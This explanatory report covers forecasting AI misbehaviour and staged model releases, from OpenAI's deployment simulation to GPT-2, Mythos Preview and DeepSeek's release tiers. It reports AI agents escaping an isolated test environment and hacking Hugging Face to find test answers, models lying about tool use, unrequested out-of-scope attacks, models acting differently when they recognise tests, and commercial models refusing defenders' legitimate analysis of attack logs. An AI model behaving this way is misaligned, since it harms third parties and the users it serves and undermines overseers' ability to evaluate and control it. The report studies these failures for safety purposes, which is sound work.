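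4. Fix the instructions for the model that does the grading, count each kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

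The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases across all categories. The older test, Challenging Prompts, covers only nine of the categories. On those nine, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

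That comparison is a little unfair to the older test. Three of its six wrong predictions were about extremism, where its result was 0% for every model, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the older test in 7 of 10. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the team analysed only after their release.

The team also measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.91 across 60 pairs, 20 for each of three releases. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are dozens of times as common as others whichever model people use. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

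### Where the forecasts failed

Reusing the old rates is hard to beat. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, the team registered a prediction that the simulation would forecast its rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows three successes and three failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

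| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Assuming no change | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. This became three times as common as before, although the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

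The simulation predicted more accurately than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so a company can't choose the better method for each category. The simulation seems more useful for warning that a rate is about to change than for estimating what it will be.

Most of the largest errors probably came from the technical setup of the tests, which OpenAI can fix. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4, so that the users and the model were the same and only the setup differed. The team estimates that without the setup problem, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. It has since changed the setup, but it will have to forecast another release to learn whether that was enough.

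The timing also weakens the result. The team registered its original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those did not significantly beat either the older test or the assumption of no change. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but, by its account, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. These appeared to beat the older test clearly. After seeing the results, the team found two errors in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them reduced the simulation's advantage over the older test so that it only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and the paper says this should not count as confirmation.

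The team deserves credit for publishing all this. But its members work for OpenAI, whose models they were judging, and another OpenAI model did the grading. If that grader misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private, but they can do a rougher version. The team also made forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An independent group could therefore check a company's broad claims, though not its exact figures.

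### How many cases a test needs

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will miss failures that are rarer than its sample is large. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough cases that this chance would be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Ruling out failure rates above 3 in 100,000 requires about 100,000 cases without a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

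Rates this low can still matter because so many people use these models. At a billion replies a day, 3 in 100,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. OpenAI's team gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and it would take 30 million to rule it out.

The formula also assumes that the grader never misses a failure and that the cases are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many cases. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions, because a model that handles one rewording well will probably handle the others well too.

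Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data. OpenAI's team assumed that its search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, but might miss anything rarer. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. On those assumptions, it needed about 700,000 conversations, rather than 100,000, to rule out a new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 3 in 100,000. The search found none in GPT-5.4. It would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where that behaviour first appeared, but the team has had no other new misbehaviour to test it on.

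### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A tester who can't run enough cases can try to extrapolate from the ones that came closest to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's replies to the same request vary. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass a test that takes one reply, even though the request has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. A tester can measure that chance by taking many replies or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

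The method measures this chance for every prompt in a small test and keeps the ten highest values. It then assumes that the highest chance grows with the number of prompts in a regular way:

−ln(−ln *p*) = *a* + *b* × ln *n*

Here *p* is the chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous of *n* prompts, and the ten highest values determine *a* and *b*. In the formula, −ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold.

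Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 0.001% chance of working and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 0.01% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. Two more falls of a fifth take it to 7.4 and then 5.9. The forecast chance is therefore 0.06% for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 0.28% for the most dangerous in 100,000, though nobody has tried that many.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models with requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts, 72% were. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical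 method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would count as close if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. A forecast that rough could still be good enough for deciding whether a safeguard needs more work, because the alternative is often a test with no failures and no estimate.

The method has more serious limits. To save computing, most experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not instructions that somebody could follow. The largest extrapolations went from hundreds of prompts to hundreds of thousands, but a popular model handles billions. The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question in the same proportions. An attacker who gets a refusal will try something else, and after a release people find uses for a model that nobody had in mind during testing.

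### Harm before release

The methods so far forecast what a model will do after release with its usual safeguards, so they don't cover cases like that of July 2026, when OpenAI's models caused serious harm before release and without those safeguards.

On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers.

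According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model that did most of this was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a forecast made for a release decision would not have covered it.

OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure in this situation, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the tendency more than 100-fold. So a forecast that was accurate for ChatGPT could have been more than 100 times too low for the setting where the harm occurred.

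The test seems to have encouraged the behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had not switched on its software for monitoring its models' reasoning during these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own conduct, made with hindsight. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view based on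 six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to analyse only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

In the earlier worked example, a laboratory that waited for a safety test lost only some of the benefit of publishing early. If the test itself could do irreversible damage, the calculation should include that damage too. Deployment simulation carries this risk when the model is an agent, because a realistic simulation would let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of files and programs. When they asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones,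 it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. But the sessions came from OpenAI's own programmers, so the result doesn't show whether a hacking test could be simulated as convincingly.

### Gaps between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models do in tests and how they behave in the world. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Deployment simulation would have a fair chance of catching this fault, because people ask about such things in ordinary conversations. Bengio and colleagues also point out that testers can't anticipate every use. Simulation would help less with this problem,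 because old conversations don't contain the requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI's team asked GPT-5.2 to judge which records of its own work came from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of ordinary test and 5.38% of those from real conversations. The format often revealed the test, for instance when a prompt read like an exam question. This shows that the model could identify tests when asked, but not that it was considering whether it was being tested while it worked.

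Measured rates of test recognition are lower, and vary a lot, when models aren't asked whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations. In one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of records. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests hardly ever mentioned being tested, but treats this as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

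Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios, which suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models. If the effect can go either way, testers can't adjust their results by a fixed amount. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. That paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model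 seemed to recognise the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that test recognition "erodes trust in the validity of some assessments."

Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests, because its prompts come from real users. On three measures of test recognition, rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. By contrast, in 62% to 76% of ordinary alignment test cases, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. But real conversations seldom include the high-stakes situations that alignment tests are meant to create, so testers still have to invent those, and a model may notice.

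### Forecasts of behaviour and forecasts of social impact

All these methods forecast what a model will write or do, which is only part of forecasting its effects on people. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 replies. Even if the simulation had predicted that figure exactly, OpenAI would not have known how many users became dependent on the model, or what happened to them. The effect depends on whether a hundred such replies go to a hundred people or to one lonely person over a month, but the simulation grades each reply separately. Similarly, a test could have counted the flattering replies from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but not the people who would act on them.

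Some harm comes from replies that no grader would object to. A model can write a polite letter for a fraudster posing as a bank, or translate so well that a company replaces its translators. Both effects could grow even if the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero.

A developer can't fully check even its forecast of how an open-weight model will behave. OpenAI can't monitor other people's copies of gpt-oss, so it could not grade a representative sample of its real replies as it did for GPT-5.4. Its worst-case tests of gpt-oss measured what a skilled attacker might get out of the model, not how often anyone would try. Forecasts are therefore easiest to score for hosted models, which are also the easiest to correct after a mistake.

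Scoring a forecast of social impact would take records that AI companies mostly don't have, such as fraud reports, hospital admissions and employment figures.

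## Staged release from GPT-2 to 2026

Developers can learn something about how people will use a model by releasing it in steps. They might publish a small version before a large one, give a few organisations access before everyone else, or host the model as a service before publishing its weights. Each step delays any benefits of the full release, so it needs to provide some other benefit, such as information about how people use the model, or protection through repairs to software that the model can attack.

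Information from a staged release is useful only if the developer can still realistically decide to withhold the weights. A company that has promised to publish on a fixed date can use the interval for repairs, but nothing it learns about misuse will affect its decision to publish. The same is true if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs, often fluently. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

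OpenAI called this decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It then released the remaining GPT-2 models from smallest to largest.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 0 |
| May | 355 million | About 80 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small gap between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest, so this stage did inform the next decision.

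Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, retrained GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for each. Partner groups at the universities of Texas and Oregon studied the model's biases and whether people could detect its text after retraining.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. It falls short because most text is genuine. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts come from GPT-2 and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would then flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

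Staging by size is limited because public use of a small model reveals little about what people would do with a large one that is good enough for tasks the small one can't do. OpenAI had to fill that gap with partner studies, which measured what the largest model could do but not how many people would want to misuse it.

### Replications and criticism

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who said he had replicated the model, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. But on 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, a language model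 slightly larger than GPT-2.

OpenAI therefore had 189 days, not 264, in which stopping the release could have made a difference. After that, it could still have withheld its own weights, but anyone who wanted a model of that size could have downloaded another. By November, the release was useful mainly as a demonstration. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available and said it had kept to its plan so that other researchers would have a complete example of a staged release.

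Many researchers had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. Hugh Zhang, who wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the weights, argued that wide access would itself protect people. He thought Photoshop had done limited damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked.

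OpenAI had replied to part of this in its announcement. It accepted that others could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. This modest claim turned out to be about right. Only a few groups caught up within six months, and one person who said he had done so was willing to withhold his model. But OpenAI's reply doesn't answer Anandkumar's complaint about reproducibility, since the researchers best placed to check OpenAI's claims had to become partners, spend tens of thousands of dollars or wait.

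### Why the lack of misuse settles little

When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done so.

The few reports of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals, who could already write their own spam, that the delay and the warnings prevented misuse, or that misuse happened and nobody noticed. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the model was harmless and that caution worked. If a harmless model would produce a quiet nine months 95% of the time, and successful caution would do so 80% of the time, the quiet period should raise their belief in harmlessness only from 50% to 54%.

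At least one use did go unnoticed at first. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had GPT-2 write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted 1,001 of them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. Weiss later told the officials and withdrew the comments, which someone trying to influence the decision wouldn't have done. When he asked people to tell the comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing.

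No wave of fake news is known to have followed the public release of the largest model's weights in November. If withholding the model had been the only thing preventing one, it should have come then. This counts against the idea that the delay by itself prevented much harm. The delay may still have helped by giving platforms and readers time to prepare, since they would have stayed prepared after the release. Separating these explanations would require a similar model released all at once, and misuse of both models would have to be easy to count.

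### The defender-first window

A staged release can also protect people if those who can repair weaknesses get the model first. Commey calls this a defender-first window and works out how likely it is to succeed. Selected defenders get the model at once, everyone else gets it at the end of the window, and adversaries may find a substitute at any time. The defenders benefit only if they deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

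Let *m* be the rate per year at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute and *t* the length of the window in years. Commey assumes that both rates are constant and that the two waits are independent. The chance that either side finishes within the window is then 1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*). If one side does finish, the chance that the defenders were first is *m*/(*m* + *s*). Multiplying these gives:

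chance of success = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The table uses Commey's assumed value of 0.95 for *s*, so adversaries wait a little over a year on average. It compares defenders who need an average of six months (*m* = 2) with defenders who need one month (*m* = 12).

| Length of window | Defenders need six months | Defenders need one month |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 30% |
| 3 months | 35% | 89% |
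| 5 months | 48% | 92% |
| 1 year | 64% | 93% |
| No end | 68% | 93% |

Making defenders faster helps much more than making the window longer. The faster group does better in three months than the slower group would with unlimited time, because the main danger for the slower group is that adversaries find another route. Commey's own baseline for *m* is 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average. The chance of success is then 42% with a three-month window and 70% with a one-year window. In another of his examples, adversaries find substitutes quickly (*s* = 4) and defenders take two years on average, so a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

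These figures are probably too high for a real window. The formula describes one representative deployment, whereas in practice some organisations install a repair months after others. It also assumes that every repair works and that none of the selected recipients leaks the model. But Commey ignores defenders outside the group who find their own substitute during the window, which understates the window's usefulness.

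Commey's comparison of four release policies, described earlier, covered 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The defender-first window came out best in 642 of them (31.3%), though in 118 of those its lead was negligible. Only open weights with safeguards came out best more often. At his baseline values, the best window was 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

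His more useful advice is to end the window when defenders have achieved specific results, since a fixed date doesn't ensure that they have. A developer could wait until defenders have tested their patches and protected particular systems and the open-source software that others depend on. It could also help organisations that can't do this alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest defender-first release of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model found flaws in every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic let selected defenders use it first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to privately telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it.

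During this stage, defenders found thousands of flaws, which provided both protection and information. Anthropic alone decided who got access, and it never moved this model to general release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Mythos Preview was still not generally available in November. Anthropic instead gave the public Claude Fable 5, a later model with filters on its hacking abilities.

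But Anthropic didn't control when the window closed. For this level of ability, it closed after four or five months, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. With Commey's adversary rate, a five-month window gives defenders about an even chance if they take six months and a 92% chance if they take one month.

According to Ding and Anderson, Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. This was a small defender-first stage, although the organisations did not get a tool for finding more vulnerabilities.

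### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has staged a release by ability instead of by customer. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with ordinary ChatGPT subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI says it plans to widen that access and relax the filters through a programme called Daybreak.

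This arrangement lets most customers use the model for ordinary work while the company gathers evidence on its dangerous capabilities. Because it relies on filters, it is less secure than withholding the whole model. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest what the model might do without the filters. In simulations with them switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

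The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the internal stage worked as intended, since it found a problem and the company acted on it. OpenAI made this decision itself, when its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and the consequences of another incident were obvious.

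Developers have more reason to withhold weights than to withhold a hosted release like this one, and at least one developer has withheld them. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. China's government had recently proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so caution may not have been Alibaba's only motive.

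Companies have also begun to delay training models, not just releasing them. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Stages that end in open weights

Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days can be enough to reveal a broken feature or a common complaint, but it is too short to show much about how criminals use a model. By Commey's formula, it would give defenders who need six months a 6% chance of protecting themselves first. Even that overestimates their chance, because attackers could use the hosted model too. Commey records no finding or decision between the two dates, so the interval looks more like a product launch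 than a test that Moonshot might have failed.

Kimi K3's hardware requirements delayed its use for longer than Moonshot did. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Anyone without access to such a system had to pay a host or wait for a smaller model.

Ding and Anderson report that by November Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced offensive hacking abilities, and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. Experience with earlier models may have contributed, since K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. But the changes also followed the proposed export ban, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

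Thinking Machines Lab has published a plan with more steps. A model would start as a hosted service for a limited group, then become available to everyone under monitoring, and might eventually be released as open weights. Before releasing the weights, the company could let customers retrain a model that stays on its computers, as it does through its service Tinker. Customers could adapt the model to their own data, and the company could still watch for misuse and cut them off. This is riskier than a service that only answers questions, because retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

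The plan also gives different groups access for different purposes. Vetted defenders could retrain a model to detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could inspect its internal workings. The company says the sequence does not have to end in open weights, and it would choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. It wants to move through the stages quickly because lessons about defence go out of date as models improve.

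Thinking Machines did not take its own Inkling models through this sequence. It relied mainly on the pre-release testing described earlier, then published the weights. Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Skipping the sequence is reasonable for a model below the frontier. The plan will matter when the company has a frontier model, and the company has not yet said what evidence would make it pause.

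### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek, whose open models have been among the most widely used, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and places it in one of three tiers.

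| Tier | Ability in the area concerned | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against "red lines", apply strict mitigations and get approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safe margin, recorded internally |

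If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). At L2 it must also consider a staged release. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists tests without guardrails as an L2 requirement, whereas 刘 reports that every model DeepSeek plans to open-source must undergo them. The broader requirement makes more sense, because the filters on DeepSeek's own service don't come with the weights.

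The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, legal, policy and product, and can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. So the people who approve a release mostly work for the company that wants to make it, and outsiders can't check the recorded safety margin. 刘 notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek also doesn't decide alone. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that Chinese state media said in October that the two companies had completed the official procedures for opening their models.

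A larger problem is that the tiers are relative to the strongest open model. A model just above that one is in L2, but if a rival publishes something better the next week, the first model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though it is as dangerous as before. The tiers therefore do nothing about small risks that add up over many releases.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI and published in November, starts from outcomes instead. Its red lines are results that nobody should accept, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. To judge how close a model comes to these lines, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. A rival's release could change some of these answers, but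 it wouldn't move the red lines. The framework's weakness is that all four answers require judgement, whereas DeepSeek can settle much of its question by comparing test scores.

The two also treat loss of control differently. The framework leaves it out of its list of risks from open weights, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though the red lines it borrows from an earlier framework do cover it. DeepSeek tests for it before publishing. DeepSeek's choice seems safer, because nobody can switch off every copy of a published model.

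### Favoured recipients, outside scrutiny and publicity

A developer that releases a model in stages has to choose who gets access first. Commey points out that restricted access also protects the developer's revenue, its data about users and its hold over customers, and that these benefits continue whether or not anyone's security improves. A company may therefore keep a model restricted for longer than society would want. It may also publish weights sooner than society would want, to undercut a competitor, while others suffer the harm from misuse.

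Recipients also tend to be large organisations that the developer already knows. Commey argues that access for a selected group can substitute for broad access only if the group resembles the people at risk in the software it covers and how fast it can act. Defenders can be left out, as happened after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. When the company's team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the commercial models it used refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. These defenders needed a model that nobody could deny them, though the case doesn't prove that open weights make defenders safer overall. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode, with logs reviewed afterwards.

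Anandkumar's complaint about GPT-2 also still applies. Thinking Machines Lab says researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for instance, that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity can switch refusal off. Giving vetted researchers this kind of access before release would help, but if the developer does the vetting, it chooses its own critics. An independent body could choose the researchers instead and let them publish what they find.

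The charge of seeking publicity is harder to answer, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling everyone how good it is. GPT-2 became famous partly for this reason. But a warning that brings publicity can still be true. The flaws Mythos Preview found were in real software, whose makers had to repair them whatever Anthropic stood to gain. A developer could make its warnings easier to believe by saying beforehand what results would lead it to stop and what results would lead it to release the model after all. OpenAI set no such test for GPT-2 and promised only to revisit the question in six months, so critics couldn't tell whether its next step followed from the evidence.

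## Disclosure norms and legal powers

Computer security researchers say in advance what will lead them to publish, but only for flaws they find in other people's software. Biologists have tried to agree on similar rules for dangerous experiments, with less success. Governments can also intervene, but only against people and companies under their jurisdiction.

### Coordinated disclosure

Telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public later, is called coordinated disclosure. It usually goes like this:

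1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software, and a deadline starts to run.
2. The maintainers reproduce the flaw and work out which versions have it. If other companies use the same code, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can tell them too.
3. The maintainers write, test and release a fix.
4. Users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

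Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers get seven days. In July 2025 the team also began a trial of early notices, in which it names the affected product within a week of reporting the flaw but gives no technical details. The notices are for companies that build on the product and need to prepare for a fix. CERT's usual deadline is 45 days.

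Researchers set deadlines because maintainers might otherwise put off fixing flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public.

Publication also attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the early victims. Attacks then became more common by a factor of up to 100,000, which exposed far more people. Reporting a flaw privately with a deadline puts pressure on the maintainers without alerting attackers straight away.

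Anyone who compares a program before and after a fix can often work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 has already done this with Firefox. As models make this easier, the 30 days that Project Zero allows after a fix will probably protect fewer people.

### When nobody can issue a patch

Coordinated disclosure suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. The provider of a hosted model can repair a fault for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard found a way past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back. Even a quick repair would have helped only people who used Moonshot's own service or chose to download a new version.

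The disclosure norm for software flaws is hardest to apply when the problem is an ability rather than a fault. If a laboratory found a better way to copy voices, for example, no single company could release a patch, so a 90-day deadline wouldn't put pressure on anyone in particular. A software patch also gives a fairly clear signal that publication has become safer. Without one, the laboratory would have to judge for itself how much preparation by banks and telephone companies was enough.

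### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced this problem in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review them.

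In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The full version would go only to scientists and health officials who needed it, for instance to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

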